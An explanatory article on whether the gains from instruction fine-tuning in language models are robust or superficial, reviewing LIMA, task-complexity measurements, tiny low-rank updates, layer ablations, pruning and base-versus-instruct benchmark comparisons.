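# Are the capabilities added by instruction fine-tuning robust or superficial?

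## What instruction fine-tuning adds, and what "superficial" can mean

Instruction fine-tuning turns a language model that only continues text into one that answers requests. It comes after pre-training, in which developers train a model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Pre-training produces a base model. Instruction fine-tuning then trains the base model on example requests paired with good responses, which produces an instruct model.

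Instruct models often score much higher than the base models they came from. On a test of school mathematics, the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, scored 6.6% and the instruct version scored 33.9% (Martra, 2025, *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*). Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning adds a skill in such cases or makes an existing one easier to bring out. Either way, the improvement may disappear when someone rewords the prompt, compresses the model or trains it on something else.

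### From base model to instruct model

A base model does not reliably answer questions, because in ordinary text a question may be followed by an answer or, as on an exam sheet, by another question. Fine-tuning makes the answer the likely continuation. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) includes a typical training example. The request is to work out how many clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The response works through two smaller questions (48/2 = 24 clips in May, then 48 + 24 = 72) and gives the final number on its own after a fixed marker.

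The training program runs the model over the request and the response, and reads off the probability that the model assigned to each token of the response. From these it computes a loss:

$$L(w) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_w(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the request, *y*₁ to *y*_T are the tokens of the response, and *w* stands for the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to the response as written. The program then works out how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

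$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this over all the pairs, often several times. Practice varies in the details. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, for instance, summed the loss over all training tokens, those of the question included.

The loss has the same form as in pre-training and does not distinguish format from skill. A training step on the Natalia problem raises the probability of both the layout (sub-questions, marker, bare number) and the arithmetic. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a model write solutions to mathematics problems, kept those with the right final answer and fine-tuned the base model on them. They say this fine-tuning was meant to teach a line-by-line format and no new skills, but only a measurement could show whether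 it also made the model better at mathematics.

Instruction fine-tuning is one kind of post-training, which means any training after pre-training. In distillation, another kind, developers train a "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of a stronger "teacher", often by fine-tuning the student on solutions that the teacher wrote. Reinforcement learning doesn't require example responses. The model produces its own, a scoring rule grades them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. The grade may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) compared base models from two model families with versions trained in each of these three ways, which helps distinguish the kinds of post-training. Most studies instead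 compare a base model with its developer's "Instruct" release, which may combine several kinds. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their comparison cannot show whether a difference comes from the data, the loss or a later round of preference training.

### The parts of a model that experiments damage

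The models in these studies are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens in the text. The MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron) processes the vector of each token separately. Both parts compute a correction and add it to the vector that came in. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer does this:

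$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

The residual stream is the running sum that passes up through the model's layers. It explains why a model can still work after an experimenter removes a layer. Nepal and colleagues set every weight in the attention and MLP parts of one layer to zero, so the layer added nothing and the vector reached the next layer essentially unchanged. Later layers then lack what that layer would have added, and a test shows which abilities needed it. A lower score does not prove that the layer stored the skill being tested. When the researchers removed one of the earliest layers, the models stopped producing coherent text, and a model in that state fails a mathematics test even if the missing layer stored no mathematical skill.

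Finer damage goes inside the MLP part. In Llama models, as Martra describes them, it has the form

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \big(xW_{\text{up}} \odot \text{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}})\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

Two matrices each expand the vector, from 2,048 numbers to 8,192 in Llama-3.2-1B. A smooth function called SiLU turns one result into gates, which multiply the other result number by number (written ⊙), and a third matrix shrinks the product back to 2,048 numbers. Each of the 8,192 intermediate positions is a neuron. Removing a neuron means deleting its entries from all three matrices. Permanently removing parts of a model is called pruning. Depth pruning removes whole layers, and width pruning removes neurons within layers. Quantization keeps the structure but stores each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16.

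### LIMA and the original hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced the word "superficial" to the debate in *LIMA*. Under their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment, their word for the training that follows, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They therefore predicted that a rather small set of examples would be enough to tune a base model.

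To test this, they fine-tuned LLaMa 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 pairs without reinforcement learning. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves in a uniform assistant's tone, and drew the last 50 from an existing instruction dataset. The set totalled about 750,000 tokens. People compared the answers of the resulting model, LIMA, with those of other systems on 300 new prompts, and rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

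Two smaller experiments supported the same conclusion. In the first, training a 7B model on up to sixteen times as much data of one kind did not improve the grades ChatGPT gave its answers, but more varied prompts and better responses did. In the second, Zhou and colleagues added 30 example conversations to the 1,000 pairs, and the share of excellent turns in test conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. They argued that so few examples could not have taught the model to converse and must have drawn out an ability it already had.

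This was strong evidence, in 2023, that a small dataset could produce answers people liked, but weaker evidence about where capabilities come from. All five comparison systems had also been fine-tuned, so the preference study did not measure improvement over a base model. Zhou and colleagues also noted that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often lead to a weak response.

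Preference ratings can also fail to reflect skill at all, so a high preference rate cannot replace a count of correct answers. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA pairs and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. GPT-4o, judging with the instructions from the LIMA study, preferred the LIMA copy's answers in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy's in 0.24%. On questions that require linking two facts, however, the judge favoured the more accurate copy, 57% to 20%.

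The hypothesis has since spread from chat to reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) 

offers a strong current version. Its starting point is that supervised fine-tuning on just 1,000 samples brought a model level with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and it concludes that reinforcement learning, distillation and prompting are all bounded by what pre-training provided. The result shows that a little training can be enough. It does not show that a great deal of training could never add anything, which is what the conclusion requires. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) takes the opposite side with some caution: much of the change that makes a chat model lies in a narrow band of stylistic tokens, but reasoning capabilities might be less superficial than that.

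### Tests with fixed scoring

Studies of the question therefore rely mostly on tests that a program can mark. Five of them recur.

- GSM8K consists of about 8,500 school word problems, roughly 1,000 of them for testing. According to Cobbe and colleagues, each takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. The Natalia problem comes from its training part.
- MATH-500 is harder. Lightman and colleagues kept back these 500 problems from a larger set when they used the rest for training, and *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes them as competition-style problems in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty.
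- MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, as *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) sets out. *UL2* (2022) gives the score for random guessing as 25%.
- IFEval tests whether a response obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a required length or format.
- TriviaQA asks for facts, and Nepal and colleagues use it as a test of recall that needs no reasoning.

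Guessing or degenerate text would score close to zero on GSM8K, but this floor can be surprisingly high on IFEval, because a text may meet a formal requirement by accident. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt a copy of Olmo3-7B with random weights and no pre-training. Their best scores were 1.1% on GSM8K and 26.6% on IFEval.

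### Five questions under one word

Vergara-Browne and colleagues trace much of the dispute to undefined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Supporters of the hypothesis have cited as evidence that fine-tuning needs few examples and has to change few weights, and that prompts can succeed without changing any. Critics have replied that performance keeps rising with more data. These arguments, and the newer experiments with damaged models, bear on at least five different questions.

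Researchers test whether a skill was already in the base model by trying to bring it out without changing any weights, for instance with a carefully written prompt or by sampling many answers. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* suggests that prompting alone can make a base model perform strongly as an assistant.

"Superficial" can mean that the change takes little information, such as a few examples, a few altered weights or a short prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure all of these on one scale, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with the model's help. A change can be small in this sense even if the base model could hardly use the skill before.

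The measured effect of instruction fine-tuning can depend on the prompt. Munjal and colleagues found that the instruct version of Llama3-70B scored almost 33 points below its base version on GSM8K without worked examples, but only about 4 points below with eight examples in the prompt. They counted a problem as solved if any of twenty attempts succeeded, and used different sampling methods for the two models, so part of the gap may come from the sampling.

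Does the skill survive structural damage to the network, such as losing a layer or some neurons, or having its weights stored less precisely? This question is about how the network carries out the skill, and the number of fine-tuning examples is not enough to answer it.

Does the skill survive later training on other material? If it disappears, a little retraining may bring it back, which would suggest that the later training had only suppressed it, or the model may have to learn it anew.

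Factual recall shows that a skill can come from pre-training and still be robust. Base models can already answer TriviaQA questions, so by the test of origin the contribution of fine-tuning is superficial. Yet Nepal and colleagues found that, apart from small fluctuations, no single layer was critical to recall. The largest drops in performance from removing one layer were between 10% and 30%, compared with 60% to 80% for mathematics.

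### Gain and retained gain

To say whether fine-tuning's contribution survives damage, one needs a measure of that contribution. The gain is the instruct model's score minus the base model's score on the same test. The retained gain is the gain that remains after both models have received the same damage, divided by the gain before it:

$$R = \frac{I_d - B_d}{I_0 - B_0}$$

*I* and *B* are the scores of the instruct and base models, 0 marks scores before the damage, and *d* marks scores after it. A value of 1 means the whole gain survived, and a value of 0 means the damaged instruct model no longer has any advantage over the damaged base model.

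A drop in the instruct model's score does not by itself show that fine-tuned skills are fragile, because the instruct model also contains everything it inherited from the base model. Suppose that an instruct model scores 80 and its base model 50, and that the same damage lowers them to 50 and 20. The instruct model has lost 30 points, but the gain from fine-tuning is still 30 and *R* is 1, because the damage hit something that both models share. In the layer experiments of Nepal and colleagues, removing certain layers ruins the instruct models' mathematics, but the base models also fail when the same layers are removed, so the weakness was there before fine-tuning.

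Martra provides all four numbers for an opposite case. Before pruning, Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.364 on IFEval in its instruct version and 0.104 in its base version. After the removal of 40% of the MLP neurons the scores were 0.146 and 0.152. The retained gain is

$$R = \frac{0.146 - 0.152}{0.364 - 0.104} \approx -0.02$$

or practically nothing. Looking at the instruct model alone, one would have said that it kept 40% of its score.

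The ratio is hard to interpret when scores are close to chance. In the same experiment, the two MMLU scores fell from 0.456 to 0.261 and from 0.311 to 0.269, barely above the 0.25 expected from random guessing. Pruning removed the gain along with nearly all the knowledge that the test could detect in the base model, so the result cannot show that the fine-tuned part was any weaker than the rest. The IFEval scores raise a similar doubt because both pruned models scored below the 26.6% that Vergara-Browne and colleagues reached with random weights, although the two studies may have scored the test differently.

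*R* also falls when both models lose the same proportion of their scores. If the scores of 80 and 50 halve to 40 and 25, *R* is 0.5, so reports should give all four scores alongside the ratio. The ratio has no useful meaning when the base model leads to begin with, as in Munjal and colleagues' comparison without worked examples. When the initial gain is only a point or two, ordinary noise in the four scores can change *R* drastically.

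## How much information and how many weights the change takes

The evidence that fine-tuning adds little is measured in numbers of examples, numbers of altered weights and lengths of prompts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues convert all three into bits.

### Task complexity

In their definition, a task consists of a set of inputs, the probability of each input and a rule for scoring outputs. For GSM8K the inputs are word problems, and the rule awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of a task *T* at score δ is the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches δ:

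$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

Without a language model, a program that solved 90% of word problems would have to contain everything it needs, from English grammar to a method for planning the calculation. Conditional complexity gives the program free access to a model's weights θ:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

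The difference between the two quantities is the information the model contains about the task at that score. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks are complex on their own but simple for a program with access to a pre-trained model.

No general method can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and kept those that no other program beat on both length and score. Each program's length is only an upper bound, since a shorter program that scores as well may exist. They had no comparable way to estimate complexity without a model, so they measured only the conditional half of the definition.

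### Three ways to build a short program

Each program is a Python script with a file of stored information. Standard software libraries don't count towards its length.

One way is for the program to store training examples, fine-tune the model on them, and then answer the test questions. To save space, it compresses the examples using the model's own predictions, so text the model predicts well takes fewer bits. A token to which the model assigned probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten.

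Another way is to store altered weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a weight matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

$$W' = W + AB$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *A* has one column and *B* has one row, the addition takes only 8,192 numbers to store. The program stores *A* and *B* for each matrix it changes.

A program can also control the model while the model is answering, without changing any weights. Such a program stores a compressed prompt with a few worked examples, sometimes preceded by an explanation of the task.

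Only the length of the finished program counts, not the search that produced it or the computing time. A program that takes hours to fine-tune a model is therefore still short if its data file is small.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied these methods to SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, three models with published training data. They took the versions from the end of the first stage of pre-training and tested them on GSM8K, IFEval and English-to-French translation. For GSM8K, they trained on an extended set of 395,000 problems. For IFEval, they had a larger model write responses and kept the 37,000 that passed an automatic check.

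### What a few kilobytes can do

With an empty prompt, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. More than half of those bits must be code, because even the shortest scripts for prompting or training on examples take about 2,800. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

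A program of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph) brought Olmo3 32B to 78.4% on GSM8K. The model itself, at 16 bits per weight, is more than 400,000 times as large.

The larger number in these ratios is the storage space of the whole model, which also covers French, law and cookery, so the ratios don't measure the share of mathematical skill that came from fine-tuning. The low starting scores also leave room for easy gains, because a model that is given a question without instructions and continues it with something other than an answer scores zero, however good it is at arithmetic. But 545 bytes could hardly contain a method for solving word problems, so most of what Olmo3 32B used to reach 72.2% must have been in its weights already.

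Higher scores required longer programs. Most of the shortest programs used prompts, most of the medium-length ones used stored examples, and most of the longest used stored weights. On IFEval, all three models reached their best scores with slightly more than 10⁷ bits (1.25 megabytes).

### Post-training shortens the program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurement on finished versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, before and after post-training. The pre-trained Olmo3 7B needed a program of about 5 × 10⁶ bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and about 2.5 × 10⁷ bits on IFEval. For the post-trained version, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits hardly improved either score. Post-training therefore cut the information needed by a factor of several hundred or more.

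The most extreme figure comes from SmolLM3, whose GSM8K score before post-training levelled off only at about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is the size of the entire model (three billion weights at 16 bits each), because the best program was a complete fine-tuned copy. This bound is probably loose, since the training set takes up only about 3 × 10⁷ bits, and a program that stored the data and repeated the training would in principle arrive at nearly the same weights.

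Post-training also raised the highest score that SmolLM3 reached, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. So post-training did more than give easier access to scores the base model could already reach with long programs, although a better program for the base model might narrow the gap.

Post-training could have been a large change even though the programs after it are short. The definition treats the model's weights as free, so it doesn't count whatever post-training stored in them. Olmo3's developers used about 45 billion tokens for post-training. Both models' post-training also included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the drop may reflect practice on these tests.

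### The power-law objection

If fine-tuning only selected a format, scores should stop rising after a small number of examples. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this prediction on base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families. They fine-tuned the models on sets of 100 to 10,000 examples, as far as the data allowed, in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require linking facts. The score *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as a power law:

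$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Under such a law, each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by the same factor, which would be about 1.8 if *b* were 4. The law can't hold indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%, but over the range tested the curves had not flattened as we would expect under the hypothesis.

They also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. This is consistent with the model learning the format quickly and the skill slowly. However, GPT-4o may have mislabeled some errors, and reasoning errors may have fallen either because the model learned to reason better or because it came to use its existing abilities more reliably.

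According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, Nathan Lambert makes a similar objection in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). He too reads the hypothesis as predicting that a little fine-tuning will bring a model to its best performance, and he rejects it because that generally does not happen.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that complexity depends on the target score. The first 70 points on GSM8K may take a few hundred bytes, and the last few points may take an enormous number. Even with their longest programs, they could not improve much on 78.4% with Olmo3 32B. On this reading, a rising curve is compatible with the hypothesis because the hypothesis concerns high scores, not the highest possible ones.

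The reply resolves the apparent contradiction but makes the hypothesis a weaker prediction. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for an adaptation to count as superficial. Without such thresholds, hardly any curve could refute the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues' finding is still evidence against the stronger version, in which a small set of examples does everything a large one could.

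### Changing only the final matrix

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define "superficial" by place instead of size. For them, superficial knowledge is whatever a model can gain by restyling its choice of tokens, with no change in how it relates tokens to each other. They kept every transformer layer of a Llama 2 base model as it was and changed only the final matrix, which turns the last layer's vector *h* into a score for each token in the vocabulary:

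$$\text{scores} = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

Chen and colleagues trained Δ*W* by distillation from the chat version of the same model. At each position in a text, the training reduced the difference between the two models' probabilities for the next token. They avoided ordinary fine-tuning data because it might have added knowledge that the chat model did not have.

The new matrix was enough to match the chat model on safety. The rate of harmful responses to a set of harmful requests fell from 66% to zero in the 7B model and from 80% to zero in the 13B model, matching the chat versions. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers to misleading questions, the 7B model's score rose from 34% to 66%, compared with 68% for the chat version.

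Mathematics scores improved less. On GSM8K, the 7B base model scored 3.7%, the version with the new matrix 14.0% and the chat model 23.0%. The 13B scores were 6.6%, 22.6% and 32.4%. The new matrix thus recovered 53% of the chat model's gain at 7B and 62% at 13B, leaving gaps of 9.0 and 9.8 points.

A problem about a bakery bill illustrates the gap. The base model added up three prices and ignored the quantities. With the new matrix, it copied the chat model's step-by-step layout and got the three subtotals right ($204, $160 and $330), but added them up to $894 instead of $694. The chat model added them correctly. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment also improves a model's ability to reason and integrate context. One arithmetic error can't establish that, but the gaps in the overall scores show that changing the final matrix alone could not produce the whole gain.

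Changing a single matrix can still mean changing many weights. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and the 7B version uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so its final matrix contains about 131 million weights. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried training only the final matrix in Olmo3 7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate. They also see no reason to limit the term "superficial" to knowledge that a single matrix can bring out. Chen and colleagues' result is therefore evidence about where the gain comes from, but it doesn't establish how much information the gain takes.

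### Compressing the weight difference

Subtracting the base model's weights from the instruct model's also measures the change directly. Two older methods compress this difference. DARE deletes a large random share of its entries and scales up the rest to compensate. BitDelta (2024) reduces the difference to about one bit per weight. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report that BitDelta loses little performance on the tasks its developers tested.

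Even at one bit per weight, the difference between the base and fine-tuned weights of a three-billion-weight model takes up 3 × 10⁹ bits, about a hundred times the size of the GSM8K training set that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used. Training on the data can produce this difference, so the size of the training set puts a tighter limit on how much information the difference contains.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further by training only a handful of numbers from the start. Their method, TinyLoRA, first breaks each weight matrix into directions ordered by the strength of their effect (a singular value decomposition) and keeps the strongest two. It then mixes these directions with fixed random matrices *P*ᵢ, and training adjusts only the coefficients *v*ᵢ:

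$$\Delta W = U\,\Sigma\,M\,V^{\top}, \qquad M = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

Here Δ*W* is what the update adds to a weight matrix *W*, *M* is the mixture of the random matrices, and *U*, Σ and *V* come from the decomposition of *W*. In the smallest versions, all the matrices in the network share coefficients, so the whole update consists of *u* numbers.

Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning and rewarded only correct answers. Training 13 coefficients, or 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions reached only 83% and 84% at the same sizes. The researchers suggest that training on a written solution makes the model learn the wording as well as the method, whereas a reward provides at most one bit per attempt, all of it about correctness.

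The size of the 15-point gain depends on how the starting score is measured. In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues list the untrained model's GSM8K score as 88.2%, a figure from an earlier study, and its score with 13 trained coefficients as 91.8%. The difference in evaluation setup alone raised the starting score by 12 points, so a good part of the 15-point gain may come from answering in the expected format.

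The starting model matters too, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through instruction fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Math, which had extra mathematical pre-training but was not an instruct model. The average scores on six mathematics tests were:

| Numbers trained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | not listed |
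| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| All (7.6 billion) | 55.2 | 59.5 |

With 196 coefficients, the Instruct model achieved 87% of the gain from full training and the Math model only 29%. This difference is consistent with earlier post-training shortening the program needed for further improvement, but two models are too few to prove it. Earlier training may also have reduced the change needed in *Tina* (2025), a family of small reasoning models made with LoRA and reinforcement learning, because they started from a 1.5B model that its developers had already distilled from a stronger reasoning model.

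Results also vary between model families. Llama barely improved with fewer than five coefficients, and it generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training. To explain the whole effect, they tentatively suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and only the style had to change, for instance towards longer solutions.

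In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested such updates on ten models from four families, including base models. They replaced reinforcement learning with a guided search that tries values for the coefficients, counts how many problems the model solves, and uses the counts to choose the next values. With up to four coefficients, the search matched or beat reinforcement learning on average. On the 7B and 8B models, it passed reinforcement learning's final accuracy after about 2,000 sampled solutions, while reinforcement learning used 101,000. The only feedback was whether each solution was right or wrong, so the search received at most about 2,000 bits, which could select a better way of using the model but could not have taught it mathematics.

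### Where the changes are

Partial adaptation applies only part of the difference between the base and instruct weights:

$$W(\lambda) = W_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(W_{\text{instruct}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

At λ = 0 the model is the base model, at λ = 1 it is the instruct model, and in between its weights are part of the way from one to the other. Plotting a test score against λ can show whether a gain builds up steadily or appears suddenly. If most of the gain appeared only close to λ = 1, even a slight reduction in the weight difference would remove it. Researchers can also set λ to 0 or 1 separately for each layer, which exchanges layers between the two models.

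Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, made such exchanges in Mistral-7B and in OLMo2 models from 1B to 32B. They chose these families because both offer versions with supervised fine-tuning and no later preference training. They also compared the structure of the base and fine-tuned models' internal vectors at each layer, on a scale where 1 means identical. In the 32B model, the similarity stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. When they fine-tuned the 13B model themselves, the attention weights in the last layer changed about twice as much as those in the early layers.

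The layers that changed most were not the best to train. Zhao and colleagues divided each network into five segments and trained LoRA additions in some of them, keeping the total number of trained weights roughly the same. On GSM8K, training a single middle segment of OLMo2-7B gave 37.5%, against 28% for training all layers. Training only the last segment of the 1B model gave 13.5%, against 19% for all layers. This agrees with the gap that Chen and colleagues found, where changes near the output were also not enough for mathematics.

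However, the 32B model scored only 32% in its best configuration, less than the 7B model, so the training probably failed to bring out much of what the larger model could do.

The layer exchanges were less informative. On MMLU, exchanging the first or last fifth of the 13B model's layers lowered the score by 0.001 or 0.002, and exchanging middle layers raised it by 0.003. Such small differences are weak evidence of which layers a skill depends on, although Zhao and colleagues point to a consistent trend across datasets. MMLU is also a poor choice here because it mainly tests knowledge from pre-training.

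Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned five models on five datasets each. They then restored the weights from before fine-tuning in one group of neighbouring layers at a time and recorded the loss on test data. Ranking the layers by this loss gave a similar order for every dataset. The average rank correlation between datasets ranged from 0.61 to 0.87 depending on the model, where 1 means an identical order.

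The layers that mattered most were those where the model's internal vectors already changed sharply before the new fine-tuning. In Llama-2-7B-chat, these were roughly layers 8 to 14. Where a fine-tuned change occurs therefore seems to depend more on the model than on the training material. However, all five models were already chat or instruct versions, and the link between sharp internal changes and important layers was weak or absent in the Llama-2-7B base model. The first round of instruction fine-tuning may have created the pattern.

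### Does small mean fragile?

A change of a few bytes sounds easy to destroy, but its size in bits does not determine how many parts of the network carry it. Suppose that damage disables each component of a network with a probability of 0.3, independently of the others. If ten components hold copies of the same instruction and any one copy is enough, the skill survives with probability

$$1 - 0.3^{10} \approx 0.99999$$

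If ten components hold ten different instructions and the skill needs all of them, it survives with probability

$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$$

The fragile skill contains ten times as much information as the robust one.

Both arrangements have rough counterparts in real models. TinyLoRA's 13 coefficients act on every attention and MLP matrix, so removing one layer removes only a small part of the update. Chen and colleagues' new matrix has 131 million weights, but restoring the original matrix would remove the entire gain in one step. Neither example settles how the skills would respond to damage elsewhere. Morris and colleagues did not test removing layers, and TinyLoRA's many small changes may all be necessary rather than redundant.

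A prompt changes no weights at all, so damage to the network can only affect what the model learned in pre-training. A gain that needs almost no new information may be robust if the pre-trained mechanisms it uses are robust, but if those mechanisms depend on one vulnerable layer, the gain does too.

The distance fine-tuning moves each weight can also matter, because rounding can erase small changes. Suppose fine-tuning changes a weight from 0.500 to 0.504. If someone then stores the weights in steps of 0.01, both values become 0.50 and that part of the change is lost. Other weights will cross a rounding boundary and move by a full step, so the effect on a skill depends on how the errors combine across the network. A change that takes few bits to describe can still be large in this sense, because one coefficient can shift millions of weights by a wide margin.

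Liu and colleagues' procedure could directly test whether the fine-tuned change is redundant or concentrated in one group of layers. Restoring earlier weights removes only part of the fine-tuned change, whereas deleting a layer also removes the weights it inherited. They reported test loss and the ranking of layers, which show that some parts of the change matter more than others, but not how much of the gain in correct answers depends on each part. Running GSM8K after each replacement would measure this. The model would keep most of its gain whichever group of layers was restored if the change is redundant, but would lose most of it when one particular group was restored if the change is concentrated there.

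## Putting the same questions to base and fine-tuned models

Researchers can also test a fine-tuned skill without changing any weights. They give a base model and its instruct version the same questions and change only the prompt, the wording or the number of attempts. If the instruct model's lead appears or disappears depending on these choices, part of the measured gain reflects how well the test conditions suit each model.

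### Worked examples in the prompt

A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, and a few-shot prompt adds some solved examples. Munjal and colleagues tested eight base models and their instruct versions with both kinds of prompt. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to about a trillion weights, and the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning ("chain of thought"). The table gives some of their GSM8K results, as the percentage of problems a model solved in at least one of 20 attempts.

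| Model | Base, no examples | Instruct, no examples | Base, eight examples | Instruct, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Without examples in the prompt, seven of the eight base models beat their instruct versions, by up to 32.67 points. With eight examples, no pair differed by more than 7.4 points, and the base model led in four of the eight pairs and the instruct model in the other four. Munjal and colleagues suggest that instruct models rely more on particular prompting patterns than on intrinsic reasoning.

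The scores more likely reflect a problem with how the models presented their answers or how the researchers read them. Without examples, the instruct version of Kimi-K2, the trillion-weight model, scored 17 percentage points lower than that of Qwen3-0.6B, yet school arithmetic can hardly be harder for Kimi-K2 than for a model a thousandth of its size. The seven larger instruct models also all scored between 58% and 72%, despite very different sizes.

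Munjal and colleagues had the two groups answer in different formats. They told the instruct models to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format, and ran a program to repair malformed output. They let the base models write freely and had a small language model pick out the answer. An instruct model could lose a point for a problem it had solved if it filled the answer field with a phrase or a sum where the grader expected a bare number. Eight worked examples show the model what an answer should look like, which would explain why adding them closed the gap.

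The chat template may matter too. During fine-tuning, it adds special markers to show where the request ends and the response begins, and an instruct model can behave oddly without them. Munjal and colleagues do not say whether their prompts included the markers.

The attempts also differed in variety. Each of a base model's 20 attempts began with a different first token. The instruct models sampled at a temperature of 0.05, where a model picks its most probable token almost every time, so their 20 attempts were probably nearly identical. Variety can greatly raise the score on this measure. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of success, at least one of the 20 would succeed about 90% of the time.

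But sampling alone cannot explain the gap. With eight examples, and presumably at the same low temperature, the larger instruct models scored above 90%, so they could solve most of the problems practically on the first try. The comparison therefore shows that changing the format can reverse the measured gain, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning harmed the models' arithmetic. Munjal and colleagues left a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

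The measured gap between base and instruct models can depend heavily on the grading program. In their MATH-500 results, the base version of Qwen3-14B led its instruct version by 10.8 points with one grader and by 0.8 with another. The researchers found that one program rejected a correct ¼ because the model had written the fraction with a different typesetting command, and that both rejected the answer "C" because it was not in brackets.

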